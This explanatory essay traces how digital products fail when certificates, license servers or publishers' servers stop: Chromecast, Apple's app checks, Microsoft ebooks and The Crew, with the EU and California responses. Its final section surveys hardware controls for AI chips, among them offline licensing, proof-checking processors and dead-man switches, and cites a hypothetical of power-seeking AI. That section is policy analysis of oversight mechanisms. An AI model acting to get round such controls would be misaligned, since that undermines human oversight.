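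The phone was rejecting the Chromecast. mensfeld.pl (2025), the blog of a programmer who owned one, explains that a phone or computer checks the Chromecast's certificate to confirm that the device is genuine. An intermediate certificate in the chain had a ten-year life and expired on March 9, according to Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025). Google's public updates did not name the cause, but the evidence for the expired certificate is strong, because owners could set up their devices again by changing the phone's date to March 8. *Borked Chromecasts are beginning to receive their update* (Cluley, 2025) reported that Google's repair moved the devices to a new certifying authority whose certificate expires in 2045.

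A signed timestamp would not have helped, because a Chromecast has to prove who made it each time a phone connects.

Google (2025) said on March 11 that it had found the cause. It began sending new firmware, the software built into the device, on March 13 and expected it to reach everyone the next day. CyberInsider (2025) noted that a Chromecast had to stay online to receive it. Google's standard troubleshooting advice recommended a factory reset, and the company warned against it only after the failure had begun. A reset Chromecast could not rejoin the home Wi-Fi, because setup required the phone app and failed on the same certificate. Google had to update the app before these devices could download the firmware, and the new app reached all users on March 20.

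### A repair channel that still works

A repair channel must not depend on the credential that has failed. The Oculus updater was part of the software that the expired certificate had disabled, so it could not deliver the repair. Mozilla could still send its repair because the root certificate was valid and could be used to sign a new intermediate certificate. Most Chromecasts updated automatically because they downloaded firmware directly from Google, without the phone having to authenticate them.

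A company can address this problem by signing updates with a separate key whose certificate expires on a different date, and by running the updater as a separate program that starts even when the main one crashes. It cannot accept unsigned repairs, because an attacker could then send malware through the same channel. A thief who stole the extra key could do a great deal of damage, so the company has a reason to keep it offline. But offline storage also slows an emergency repair, as Mozilla found when its engineer had to travel to reach the root key. Mozilla concluded that it needed a way to push updates quickly "especially when" everything else was down.

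Microsoft must solve a similar problem by the middle of 2027. PCs use certificates to confirm that they are connected to the real Windows Update servers, and Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) states that some of these expire on May 17 and June 19 of that year. Microsoft is sending replacements to most PCs in its monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need action by an administrator. According to TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026), a PC that stays switched off until the summer of 2027 may be unable to download the replacement certificates it needs to receive further updates.

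### Apple's server was reachable but slow

The Mac failure involved a check for revoked certificates, not an expired certificate. When somebody opens an app from outside Apple's store, macOS may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. It does this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard also used for website certificates. Apple designed the check to fail open, so that apps would still start on a Mac without an internet connection.

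On November 12, 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, many Mac apps opened very slowly or not at all. According to the incident report that Apple (2020) filed with Mozilla, successful checks began to decline at 11:54 a.m. Pacific time and returned to normal at 1:43 p.m. Apple estimated that the problem affected about 60% of the traffic. The fault was in Apple's content delivery network, the computers around the world that deliver answers to these checks, while the system that produced the answers was healthy. Apple's monitoring did not cover every region properly, and its first alert came 52 minutes after the decline began.

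*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a blog post that collects users' reports, includes the finding that disconnecting a Mac from the internet or blocking Apple's server made its apps work again. Either step made the connection fail at once, so macOS skipped the check, as Apple had intended. A Mac that could still reach the server sent its request and waited for a response. Daring Fireball (2020) concluded that Apple had apparently not designed the check for a server that was reachable but did not respond.

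A program gets an error when a server is missing but no response when a server is slow, so fail-open behavior needs a limit on how long the program waits. Suppose 60% of checks get no answer. With a 60-second limit, the average app takes an extra 36 seconds to open. With a two-second limit, the average delay is 1.2 seconds. Most people would think a computer with the 36-second delay was broken. Apple did not publish its limit, though the journalist Adam Engst asked why it was so long.

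A short time limit has to cover the whole exchange, because a server that sends one character every second could otherwise keep the program waiting indefinitely. macOS also has to record that the server is failing and skip further checks. Otherwise, an app that triggers ten checks in a row would wait 20 seconds under a two-second limit. Engineers can find such faults only by testing with a server that accepts connections and then stalls. Apple's check would have passed the more obvious test of unplugging the network cable.

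The limit can also be too short for people with slow connections, whose Macs would then skip checks that the server was about to answer. A Mac could instead open the app immediately and close it if the server later reports that Apple has revoked the certificate. A malicious app would then run for a few seconds, which may be long enough to do harm.

Early accounts give different reasons for the slow server. CryptoHack, a site that teaches cryptography, attributed it to millions of people downloading Big Sur. Apple said that one configuration error had stopped Macs from storing the server's responses and that a separate error had affected the delivery network, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*. Apple was in a better position to know, but the two explanations could both be true, since Macs that cannot store responses have to request them more often.

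Afterwards, the developer Jeff Johnson noticed that Apple seemed to have extended the life of a stored answer from five minutes to 12 hours. With five-minute answers, a 109-minute failure affects every app that somebody opens more than five minutes after the failure starts. If answers last 12 hours and expire at evenly spread times, only about 15% expire during the failure. However, an app whose certificate Apple has just revoked may keep opening for up to 12 hours.

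Apple also began using outside delivery networks alongside its own by early 2021. It had promised that within a year it would also encrypt the checks, add strong protections against server failure, and add a setting to turn the checks off. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) found that these promises had disappeared from Apple's support page by late September 2023. Privacy Guides, a site that recommends privacy tools, reports that the checks are now encrypted but that Apple has not added the setting. The current version of Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* says a separate malware check is resilient to server failures, but does not say the same about the certificate check.

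On iPhones, Apple applies a stricter rule to apps that developers install directly for testing. On March 10, 2026, a developer reported in *ppq.apple.com returning 502 Bad Gateway* (2026), a thread on Apple's forum, that none of these apps would start. The phone displayed a message that it needed an internet connection to verify the developer, although it had one. The server was returning errors, and the phone blocked the apps because it could not complete the check. An Apple engineer later confirmed in the thread that Apple had fixed problems with the service.

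### Why browsers let an unanswered check pass

Web browsers mostly fail open on revocation checks, meaning they load the page even if the check can't be completed. Engineers call this soft-fail. Browsers have to allow for dropped connections, hotel logins and pages that depend on many servers. Suppose a page loads material from 20 sites, each with a different certificate issuer, and each issuer's revocation server is up 99.9% of the time. If the browser failed closed, about 2% of page loads would break even though every website was working.

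The usual security objection is that an attacker can block the check. CryptoHack pointed out that Mac users blocked it themselves in November 2020, when they shared instructions for blocking Apple's server. Many probably never removed the block, since it caused no noticeable trouble. But the objection is weaker for Mac apps than for websites, because an attacker who sends someone a malicious program, by email for example, seldom controls that person's network.

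Chrome's short list avoids the online check, but a full list of revoked certificates became too long to send to everyone. CryptoHack recommended CRLite, which compresses the full list with Bloom filters, compact tables that can test whether an item is in a set without storing the item. With either list, the issuer doesn't learn which sites the user visits, but new revocations don't reach the user until the list is updated. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) estimated that an older list on Macs could take two weeks or more to spread a revocation, compared with minutes for the online check.

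Fast revocation also spreads the effects of mistakes quickly. A few weeks before the Mac failure, Apple temporarily revoked a certificate belonging to HP, and the company's printer software stopped working on many Macs. In October 2026 the web company GoDaddy revoked 403,643 website certificates because of an error in its documentation, according to Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026). Browsers then warned visitors away from legitimate sites, including government ones. Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026) reproduces a notice in which one affected company said that nobody had compromised its certificate and that the problem was "purely a compliance issue". Failing open did not help these sites because their certificates really had been revoked, even though there was no attacker.

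### Certificates that last weeks

Certificates with short lives reduce the need for revocation. If an attacker steals a key at a random moment, half the certificate's life remains on average, which is a year and a half for a three-year certificate but about 24 days for a 47-day one. An attacker who blocks the revocation server therefore gains little time if the certificate is short-lived.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate issuers and browser makers, approved a schedule for reducing the maximum lifetime of website certificates. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the maximum fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Cisco, which makes network equipment, advised customers to renew before the first deadline to keep a longer-lasting certificate for a while.

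Certificates with shorter lives need more renewals, and each renewal is a chance to repeat the mistake that disabled the Rift. Suppose an organization renews 100 certificates by hand and misses one renewal in 200. It will miss about one a year with 200-day certificates and about four a year with 47-day certificates. Large companies still seem to miss renewals. On August 31, 2026, some customers could not connect to Microsoft's email service, and Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reported error messages that pointed to an expired certificate.

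But nobody should renew 47-day certificates by hand. Software can do it, and a procedure that runs every month is more likely to work than one that staff carry out once a decade, as with the Chromecast. If the software renews each certificate after 30 days, engineers have 17 days to repair a failed renewal before visitors notice. The website then depends on its issuer much as Photoshop depends on Adobe, through a periodic check with a grace period.

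This works for web servers because they are always online and someone maintains them. If a Chromecast with a 47-day certificate sat in a drawer for two months, the certificate would have expired, and the device would need a working way to get a new one before it could play anything.

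## Ebooks and games withdrawn after sale, 2019 to 2026

Oculus, Mozilla, Apple and Google repaired their failures because they wanted people to keep using the products. A company that has decided to close a service has no such reason to restore it, so its customers get only what it chooses to offer or the law requires. Microsoft refunded its ebook customers in full in 2019, but Ubisoft gave most owners of the racing game The Crew nothing in 2024. The resulting anger led to lawsuits, a failed bill in California and a petition to the European Commission with almost 1.3 million signatures.

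### Microsoft refunds the ebooks it removes

Microsoft opened its ebook store in 2017 to compete with Amazon, Apple and Barnes & Noble, according to KQED's *Microsoft to Close Its E-Library, Will Refund Users for E-Books*. It stopped selling books on April 2, 2019. Microsoft's *The books category is closing* told customers that they could read their books until early July, when the company would remove them from Edge, the browser customers used to read them. The Register's *This weekend you better read those ebooks you bought from Microsoft* explained that Microsoft was turning off the servers that confirmed each purchase. The ebook customers lost all their books in the same month, whereas MSN Music's customers would have lost their songs gradually, as their computers wore out.

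Microsoft refunded the full price of every book to the card the customer had used. This was generous, since many customers had presumably read the books by then. People who had paid with a gift card, or whose card was no longer valid, got credit for Microsoft's store, but they couldn't spend it on books because the store no longer sold them.

The refund didn't cover the cost of rebuilding a library. For example, a customer who had bought 40 books on sale at $6 each would get back $240, but would pay $400 to replace them at a store that charged $10 each, and would have to find every book again. Customers also lost their free books, and a refund of the purchase price gave them nothing for those.

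Customers also lost the notes they had written in their books. Microsoft offered $25 in store credit to anyone who had annotated a book before April 2, no matter how much they had written or highlighted.

The Register listed alternatives for Microsoft, including removing the check, supplying copies without DRM, selling the business or keeping a minimal server running. It asked how much a DRM server could cost a company with $16.5 billion in annual profit. Some of these options were probably harder than they sound, because publishers would have had to agree to unprotected copies. Microsoft said only that it was "streamlining the strategic focus" of its store. Newcomb (2019) noted in *Microsoft Is Pressing Delete on Customers’ Digital Bookshelves* that the company was not a leader in ebooks, which may also explain why it could afford to refund everyone.

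### UltraViolet customers take their films with them

UltraViolet, a service that tracked people's digital film purchases, closed on July 31, 2019, the same month that Microsoft removed its ebooks. A group of film studios, retailers and technology companies had launched UltraViolet in 2011 so that a film bought in one participating store would also play through another. Most UltraViolet customers could keep their films after the service closed.

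This was possible because UltraViolet only recorded who had bought what. Each store ran its own license servers and streamed the films itself. When a customer linked an UltraViolet account to a store, the store received a copy of the record and could keep honoring it after UltraViolet closed. The group announced the closure six months ahead and told customers to link their accounts to at least one store before the deadline.

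For a film collector this was better than a refund because the films stayed in the collection. But people who missed the announcement could lose their films, and the new store also used DRM, so customers now depended on another company's server. The arrangement also had to be in place before the closure. Microsoft could have moved its ebook customers this way in 2019 only if a rival had been willing to supply books it had not been paid for.

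### The Crew closes, including for solo players

Ubisoft released The Crew in December 2014. Players could play its story alone, but the game needed a constant connection to Ubisoft's servers. Ubisoft stopped selling it on December 14, 2023, and shut down the servers on March 31, 2024, giving players 108 days' notice. After the shutdown, nobody could play any part of the game, even from a disc. Ubisoft blamed server infrastructure and licensing constraints, and offered refunds only to some recent buyers.

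In November 2024, two players sued Ubisoft in a federal court in California, arguing that the company had led them to believe they were buying the game when they were only renting access to it. Ubisoft replied that the players had received what they paid for, because it had stated on the packaging that they were buying a license and that online access could end. It also argued that they had sued too late. The players then cited an activation code with a printed expiry date of 2099, and argued that the game's currency should count as a gift certificate, which generally cannot expire under California law. In the spring of 2025, the two sides were still disputing whether the case should go ahead.

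In France, the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir began legal action over the game on March 31, 2026, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026). European law could be less favorable to Ubisoft's defense, because a term letting a company end a service at will may not bind the customer even if it was printed on the box.

In September 2024 Ubisoft promised offline modes for the sequels The Crew 2 and The Crew Motorfest, and The Crew 2 got one in October 2025. The original The Crew did not get one, although Ubisoft had promised in 2010 to provide offline patches for its always-online games. In September 2025 a group of fans released The Crew Unlimited, a program that imitates Ubisoft's server and lets people who own the PC version play again, alone or together. The program shows that such a game can run without its publisher, but not what an official version would have cost, since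 the fans did not have to negotiate licenses with car makers or support customers.

### The word "buy" in California

Newcomb cites a 2016 study by researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that most people who click "buy now" on digital content wrongly believe they own it as they would a printed book. They think they can keep it, lend it and leave it in a will.

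California's AB 2426, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, addresses this misunderstanding by barring stores from using "buy" or "purchase" for a digital product unless they clearly tell the customer that the sale is for a license. A store can either have the customer acknowledge that they are getting a license and that the seller may withdraw access, or display a plain notice with a link to the terms. Steam began showing such a notice at checkout in October 2024.

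The law does not apply to subscriptions, or to products the seller cannot take back, such as a file the customer can download and use offline permanently. A store that sells DRM-free games can therefore keep using the word "buy" without a notice. This gives sellers a small reason to offer products that don't depend on a server, though adding a notice at checkout is much cheaper than changing a game.

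AB 2426 gives buyers no refund and no right to continued use. It may help a publisher in court, because a customer who has clicked past a clear notice will find it harder to claim they were misled. The law doesn't require the notice to state how long the servers will run.

### Permission to repair an abandoned game

Soghoian's 2008 request to let customers break DRM after a store's servers closed failed for lack of evidence of harm. In 2015, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption to game players. They may bypass the authentication check in a lawfully acquired game once the publisher has announced the end of support and shut down the server that performed the check, or once that server has been unavailable for six months.

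The exemption applies only to games that are otherwise complete on the player's own machine. If the server also supplied copyrighted parts of the game, such as missions or maps, the exemption does not allow players to recreate them. It covers play on the owner's own computer or console, but not online matches against other people. It also does not permit anyone to distribute a tool for breaking the protection, so in principle each owner has to work out how to break it, which very few can.

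Since 2018, libraries, archives and museums have also been able to restore some games that relied more heavily on a server, provided they lawfully hold a copy of the server program, which publishers rarely give out. Visitors have to use the restored games on the premises, and in 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against letting researchers use them remotely.

In effect, this permits the buyer to attempt a repair, but the publisher has no duty to help and may have designed the game so that repair is impractical.

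### The Stop Destroying Videogames initiative

Ross Scott, a YouTuber, started the Stop Killing Games campaign in 2024 after The Crew closed. Its main project in Europe was a European citizens' initiative, which is a formal petition to the European Commission. The Commission must answer an initiative that gets a million valid signatures and enough support in at least seven EU countries, but it does not have to do what the initiative asks. The organizers collected signatures for a year, until July 31, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced assessment for European Citizens' Initiative "Stop Destroying Videogames"* (2026) gives the verified total as 1,294,188, with the required support in 24 countries.

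The initiative asked for a law requiring publishers to leave the games they sell in a playable state. A publisher could still close its servers, but would first have to provide "reasonable means" for the game to work without them. The organizers did not ask for ownership of the games or for publishers to spend money on them after support had ended. They also told the Commission and Parliament that the duty should apply only to games not yet developed.

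On June 16, 2026, the Commission declined to propose such a law. Its reply, *on the European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), concludes that the duty would not be proportionate, for several reasons:

- Copyright holders may decide how others use their works and when a license ends. A game may also contain trademarks and other material that its publisher has licensed for a limited time, and its server software may include trade secrets.
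- Publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and renewed licenses, in an industry where one survey found that 26% of European developers had lost their jobs within a year.
- Players could face security and safety risks once nobody maintained a game, and badly run private servers could harm the publisher's reputation.
- Consumer law already gives buyers rights to information and, in some cases, a refund.

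In PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games says 'the fight goes on'*, the organizer Moritz Katzner calls the decision "nothing surprising to anyone". The UK government had given a similar answer in 2025, saying it had no plans to change consumer law on disabled games.

### How much of the price European law returns

The Commission's last reason depends on how well those existing rights protect buyers. EU law sets no minimum period for keeping a game running. But under the Digital Content Directive, which has applied since January 1, 2022, a publisher breaks the contract if it ends a game sooner than the buyer could reasonably expect. The buyer can then end the contract and reclaim part of the price. Once a publisher has decided to close a game, it must also warn players, who might otherwise keep spending money in it.

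The Commission gives the example of a five-year contract, paid in advance, that the provider ends after four years. The buyer gets back the share of the price for the fifth year, which would be €12 of €60. Most games have no stated term, so somebody has to decide how long a reasonable buyer would have expected the game to last. That depends on the kind of game, how the publisher advertised it and how long similar games run. If the refund simply followed the unused time, it would be

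refund = price × (expected life − time since purchase) / expected life,

with nothing due once the expected life is over. The table applies this to a €60 game.

| Time from purchase to shutdown | Refund if buyers could expect 3 years | Refund if buyers could expect 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €40 | €54 |
| 2 years | €20 | €48 |
| 5 years | €0 | €30 |
| 9 years | €0 | €6 |

The result depends heavily on the expected life, and no court has settled how to measure it. When the Commission replied, the EU's highest court had not yet interpreted the directive. A publisher will argue for three years and a player for ten, but the sum at stake hardly justifies hiring a lawyer. A publisher can also settle the matter by clearly stating a short term before the sale.

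This is much less than Microsoft gave its ebook customers, who got the full price back however long they had owned a book. The calculation treats a game as a service that the buyer uses up over time. People who thought they were buying a permanent copy would reject that premise. The Commission reports that BEUC (the European consumer organization) and UFC-Que Choisir made this objection, saying that buyers mainly want to keep their games and are less interested in compensation.

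The refund also covers in-game purchases that are lost when the game shuts down, and players should get back any money they converted into game currency but never spent. For people who have spent hundreds of euros on items in a free game, this may matter more than a refund of the purchase price.

### The dispute over a duty to keep games playable

Publishers argue that a large online game has no single server program to hand over. It may rely on dozens of connected services that match players, catch cheats and store progress, some of them run by other companies. The publisher may have no right to pass on the software it has licensed, and it cannot give players the use of a cloud provider's systems. Engineers would have to rebuild the game to work without these services when it earns the least. *Sending Games to a Farm Upstate*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's criticism of a similar proposal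 in California, adds that maintaining an online service forever can become an "untenable burden".

The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents large US publishers, objected that the California proposal could leave developers "keeping old systems running instead of creating new games", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The Stop Killing Games movement hits another major milestone*. Some publishers might also respond to a duty in Europe by making fewer ambitious online games, and players would then miss out on games they would have enjoyed for years before any shutdown.

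The campaign replies that publishers would not have to keep servers running. "The bill does not require perpetual server support," Katzner said of the California proposal, according to Gaming Amigos. A publisher could release an offline mode, or a program that lets players run their own servers, and then shut down its own. The European proposal covers only future games, so developers could plan for a shutdown from the start by choosing components they are allowed to pass on and negotiating licenses that cover copies already sold.

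This answers the objection about eternal servers. It also weakens the argument about licenses, because publishers already let buyers keep some licensed games. Microsoft stopped selling the racing game Forza Horizon 4 in December 2024, when its licenses for cars and music were running out, but people who had bought it can still play it. The campaign's answer is weaker for a game played entirely in matches between a hundred strangers. An offline mode would leave players with no opponents, and a server that players can run themselves may need parts that the developer cannot get on suitable terms.

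"Reasonably functional" is also vague. A solo mode might satisfy players of The Crew but would seem useless to players of a purely competitive game. A developer would have to guess, years in advance, which features a court would require.

But the objections are weak for a single-player game that contacts a server only to confirm the purchase. The publisher can remove that check without revealing trade secrets, and nobody has to moderate an offline game. The Commission acknowledges that some games require a connection only for authentication and DRM, and reports the consumer groups' view that these could easily remain playable. It then rejects the general duty without considering a narrower one for such games. EA's offline update for SimCity suggests that even a game built around a server may be adaptable to offline play, although that update took a year to arrive.

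The Commission states that games from smaller studios tend to remain playable, while live-service games, which publishers update continually, and many mobile games close more often. The cost of a duty would therefore fall mainly on companies that run large online services, though it could be very expensive for a small studio with one online game.

Neither side has a good answer for bankruptcy. A publisher that has run out of money can't pay for an offline patch or refunds, and a court order would not change that. Buyers would be safe only if the developer had finished the offline version before release, or had deposited it with somebody who could publish it later. Either precaution costs money for every game, including those that never shut down.

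The European Games Developer Federation (EGDF), which represents national associations of developers, wants more support for museums and archives. It proposes that European countries collect games and their server programs before they disappear, and that archives be free to emulate missing servers. This would preserve games for history and research but would do little for someone at home with a disc that no longer works.

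### California's Protect Our Games Act fails

A California bill, AB 1921, the Protect Our Games Act, came closer to creating a duty for publishers. Assembly member Chris Ward introduced it in February 2026. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, a publisher would have had to warn players before closing a service that a game needed for ordinary use, and then either keep the game usable or give refunds. GovBuddy's *AB 1921* reproduces a version under which only the Attorney General or a district attorney could sue.

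A publisher free to choose between a patch and refunds will usually take the cheaper one. If a patch costs $1 million and the refund is $20 per copy, a publisher with 10,000 buyers would pay $200,000 in refunds rather than patch the game. With 200,000 buyers, refunds would cost $4 million, so the publisher would pay for the patch. A rule allowing this choice would tend to save popular games and compensate the owners of obscure ones. That makes economic sense but does little to preserve games that few people bought.

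Lawmakers amended the bill several times. Rodriguez-Amat describes a version that guaranteed ordinary use for three years after the last sale or download. That version excused publishers from enabling continued play when security or legal reasons made it impossible. Under a three-year rule, Ubisoft would have had to keep The Crew running until at least December 2026, instead of closing it less than four months after sales ended.

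The Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16 on May 27, 2026. In a Senate committee on June 29, four members voted for it and three against, but it needed six votes from the 11-member committee, and LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records that it failed. Rodriguez-Amat wrongly reported the vote as a victory. The other four members did not vote, and Video Games Chronicle's *US bill requiring paid games to be playable after they shut down* quotes a campaign volunteer's complaint that an abstention "has the same practical effect as a no".

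The committee agreed unanimously to allow another vote, but LegiScan lists no further action. California's two-year session has since ended (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, November 5, 2026), so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

According to Slashdot's *California Bill To Preserve Online Games Fails Committee Vote*, the volunteer blamed the defeat on an ESA lobbyist and said that the campaign had got this far without paid staff or in-person lobbying. The campaign planned to return in the next session with money and lobbyists, and to try other states. The senators who abstained may have had other reasons.

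### The code of conduct and the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission offered a voluntary code of conduct instead of a law. It plans to begin talks with publishers and consumer groups by the end of 2026. The code could cover continued access to a game's main features, online store labels that warn of a possible shutdown, and cooperation with museums. No draft seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission also promised to report by the end of the year on how the Digital Content Directive works, including when companies discontinue products.

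Publishers could ignore a voluntary code, and those most likely to close games abruptly have the least reason to sign it. But Lewis Silkin, a law firm that advises game companies, warned that regulators and judges could use such a code as a benchmark. If most publishers promised a year's notice and an offline mode where possible, for example, a buyer could more easily argue that any customer should reasonably expect the same. The code would then have some legal force under the directive, even though the Commission declined to legislate.

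The campaign's main hope in Europe is now the Digital Fairness Act, a broader consumer law that the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) had reported the change of strategy in June. The proposal would ban selling loot boxes (paid random rewards) to players under 18 and require games to show prices in real money. Its main measures do not include rules on shutdowns, according to Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026), but the campaign plans to ask members of the European Parliament to add them.

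Scott said in June that the campaign had majority support in Parliament. Even if that majority holds when members vote on a specific text, EU governments must also agree. They will hear strong opposition from the industry, which is already fighting the rest of the proposal. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two trade bodies warned it would be "game over for the European games industry". Petrov notes that the act would probably take effect a year after its adoption, so no amendment could help players before then.

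In the United States, the campaign was also considering a federal bill, according to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*. By December 2026, neither the EU nor California had adopted a general duty to keep a game playable after its servers close. A European buyer may be able to claim part of the price back. In California, stores must tell buyers before the sale that they are getting only a license.

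## AI chips that stop without a fresh license, 2023 to 2026

Buyers of The Crew complained that a company could switch off a game they had paid for. A proposed scheme called offline licensing would deliberately create the same power over the processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI systems. A chip would halt after a set amount of work unless its owner gave it a new signed license. The chip wouldn't need a network connection, but its owner would depend on someone continuing to issue licenses.

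### What the licenses are for

One aim of offline licensing is to make stolen and smuggled chips useless. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that computers containing its chips are being smuggled there. Today a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one. With offline licensing, its new owner would have to lie to a regulator to get each license, and the licenses would end if an inspector found the chip missing from its registered site.

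The other aim is to let an authority halt dangerous training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures to stop anyone from training AI models with more than an agreed amount of computation. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. An authority could then withhold licenses while governments decided what to do.

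Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because anyone can copy those. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end data center AI chips, so a rule for them could exempt phones and home computers. Buyers in some countries might even benefit, because if the US government could find and deactivate chips that ended up in China, it would have less reason to ban sales to countries that smugglers use as a route.

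The case for licensing is stronger against smuggling than against dangerous training. A chip without a license stops whatever it is computing, which is what a government wants for a smuggled chip. But a company training a dangerous model may also be using the same kind of chip to answer hospital inquiries. Unless the authority knew whose chips were doing the training, it would have to stop much harmless work as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a capable model, so any fixed limit goes out of date.

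### Hardware that checks a proof

Some kinds of control over hardware need no continuing supply of licenses. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed "provable contracts", meaning secure hardware that carries out an action only if it complies with a formal rule, one precise enough for a computer to check. Depending on the contract, the hardware might require a valid signature, a mathematical proof or both. A DNA synthesis machine could be limited to making sequences that come with a proof of safety, and a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, could be limited to running certified programs. The hardware is meant to make violations physically impossible, rather than threaten punishment afterward as a law does.

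The proof comes with the program, an arrangement that the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s and called proof-carrying code. Whoever writes the program also supplies a proof that it obeys the rule, for example that it never sends the contents of a certain part of memory outside the device. The chip checks the proof line by line and runs the program only if every step follows from the ones before. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. The chip can also keep a record of the proofs it has accepted, so it needs to check each program only once, much like activation without a server.

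The hard part is writing the rule, because nobody has a formal definition of "does not harm people", although simpler rules such as "nobody gets in without a valid password" can be made formal. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs of easier properties would still be very valuable, especially in computer security. They also expect that most programs with such proofs would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. This is a serious limitation because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so a chip that required a full proof of safety would block most of the work people buy AI chips to do. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but that doesn't settle which properties to prove.

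A version of this idea for DRM is more than a decade older. In 2012 the programmer Edward Yang, writing as ezyang in *How to build DRM you can trust*, described a processor with a built-in proof checker and a set of published rules. Its owner could run any program, including a homemade one, that came with a proof that it followed the rules. Yang contrasted this with systems that run only programs signed with a company's private key, which let the company decide what the owner may run.

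Most of Yang's examples were machines with a computer inside. A rule for a car might require the wheels to respond to the steering wheel within a set number of milliseconds, and a rule for a radio might limit it to legal frequencies. Yang conceded that the scheme could not stop people from copying films, because anyone can point a camera at a screen. A company might also write its rules so narrowly that only its own software could satisfy them.

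A proof checker has a great advantage in availability over the license servers of MSN Music or Ubisoft. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the processor can still check proofs, even for programs written years later.

### When an authority has to answer

A proof checked against a fixed rule stays valid forever, so an authority has to act only when something may change after the device leaves the factory, such as which programs it trusts, which approvals have been withdrawn or how long it may run.

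| What the device checks | What it needs later | What happens if the authority falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| A proof, against a fixed rule | Nothing | Old and new programs run |
| A signature on each program | A signature for every new program | Approved programs run, but new ones can't |
| An expiry date in a program | A reliable clock | The program stops on the date already set |
| A list of revoked approvals | Updated lists | Approvals stay valid, even those the authority meant to withdraw |
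| A rule that can change | Signed changes | The old rule stays in force |
| A license for a set amount of work | New licenses | The device stops when its allowance runs out |

Tegmark and Omohundro provide for changing rules through "meta-contracts", which control how other contracts can be created or updated. A meta-contract might, for instance, require a vote under a set procedure. If no further vote is held, the machines keep running under the old rule.

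Revocation and rule changes work only if a message reaches the chip, and Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Recurring licenses avoid this problem because the chip stops unless it receives a new license. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that stops a train if the driver lets go.

Tegmark and Omohundro call the same thing a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens that a GPU needs to keep running. They credit the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who published it in 2022. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them out among its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria bred to need a rare chemical so that they die if they escape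 from the laboratory, though such bacteria would also die inside the laboratory if the chemical ran out.

Secure hardware can also erase its keys or destroy part of itself when its sensors detect an intruder. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector", meaning that someone who couldn't use a chip could still trigger its defenses and ruin it for the owner. Accidents could also trigger them. If 100,000 chips each had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per year, the owners would lose about ten a year, which a large company would hardly notice. A power surge that set off every sensor in one building would be much worse.

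### A license delivered as a small file

Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp, each writing with colleagues, proposed offline licensing for AI chips in separate broad reviews of ways to govern computing hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie credits both groups and works out the simplest version that a chipmaker could install through a firmware update.

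Each license is a short file containing the ID of one chip, a license ID and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs it. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts up, it confirms that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and looks in its memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
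3. If everything matches, it records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it displays an error message and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in 6.8 days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely, which makes the rule easy to write into a regulation. The design is meant only to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need to measure what they compute.

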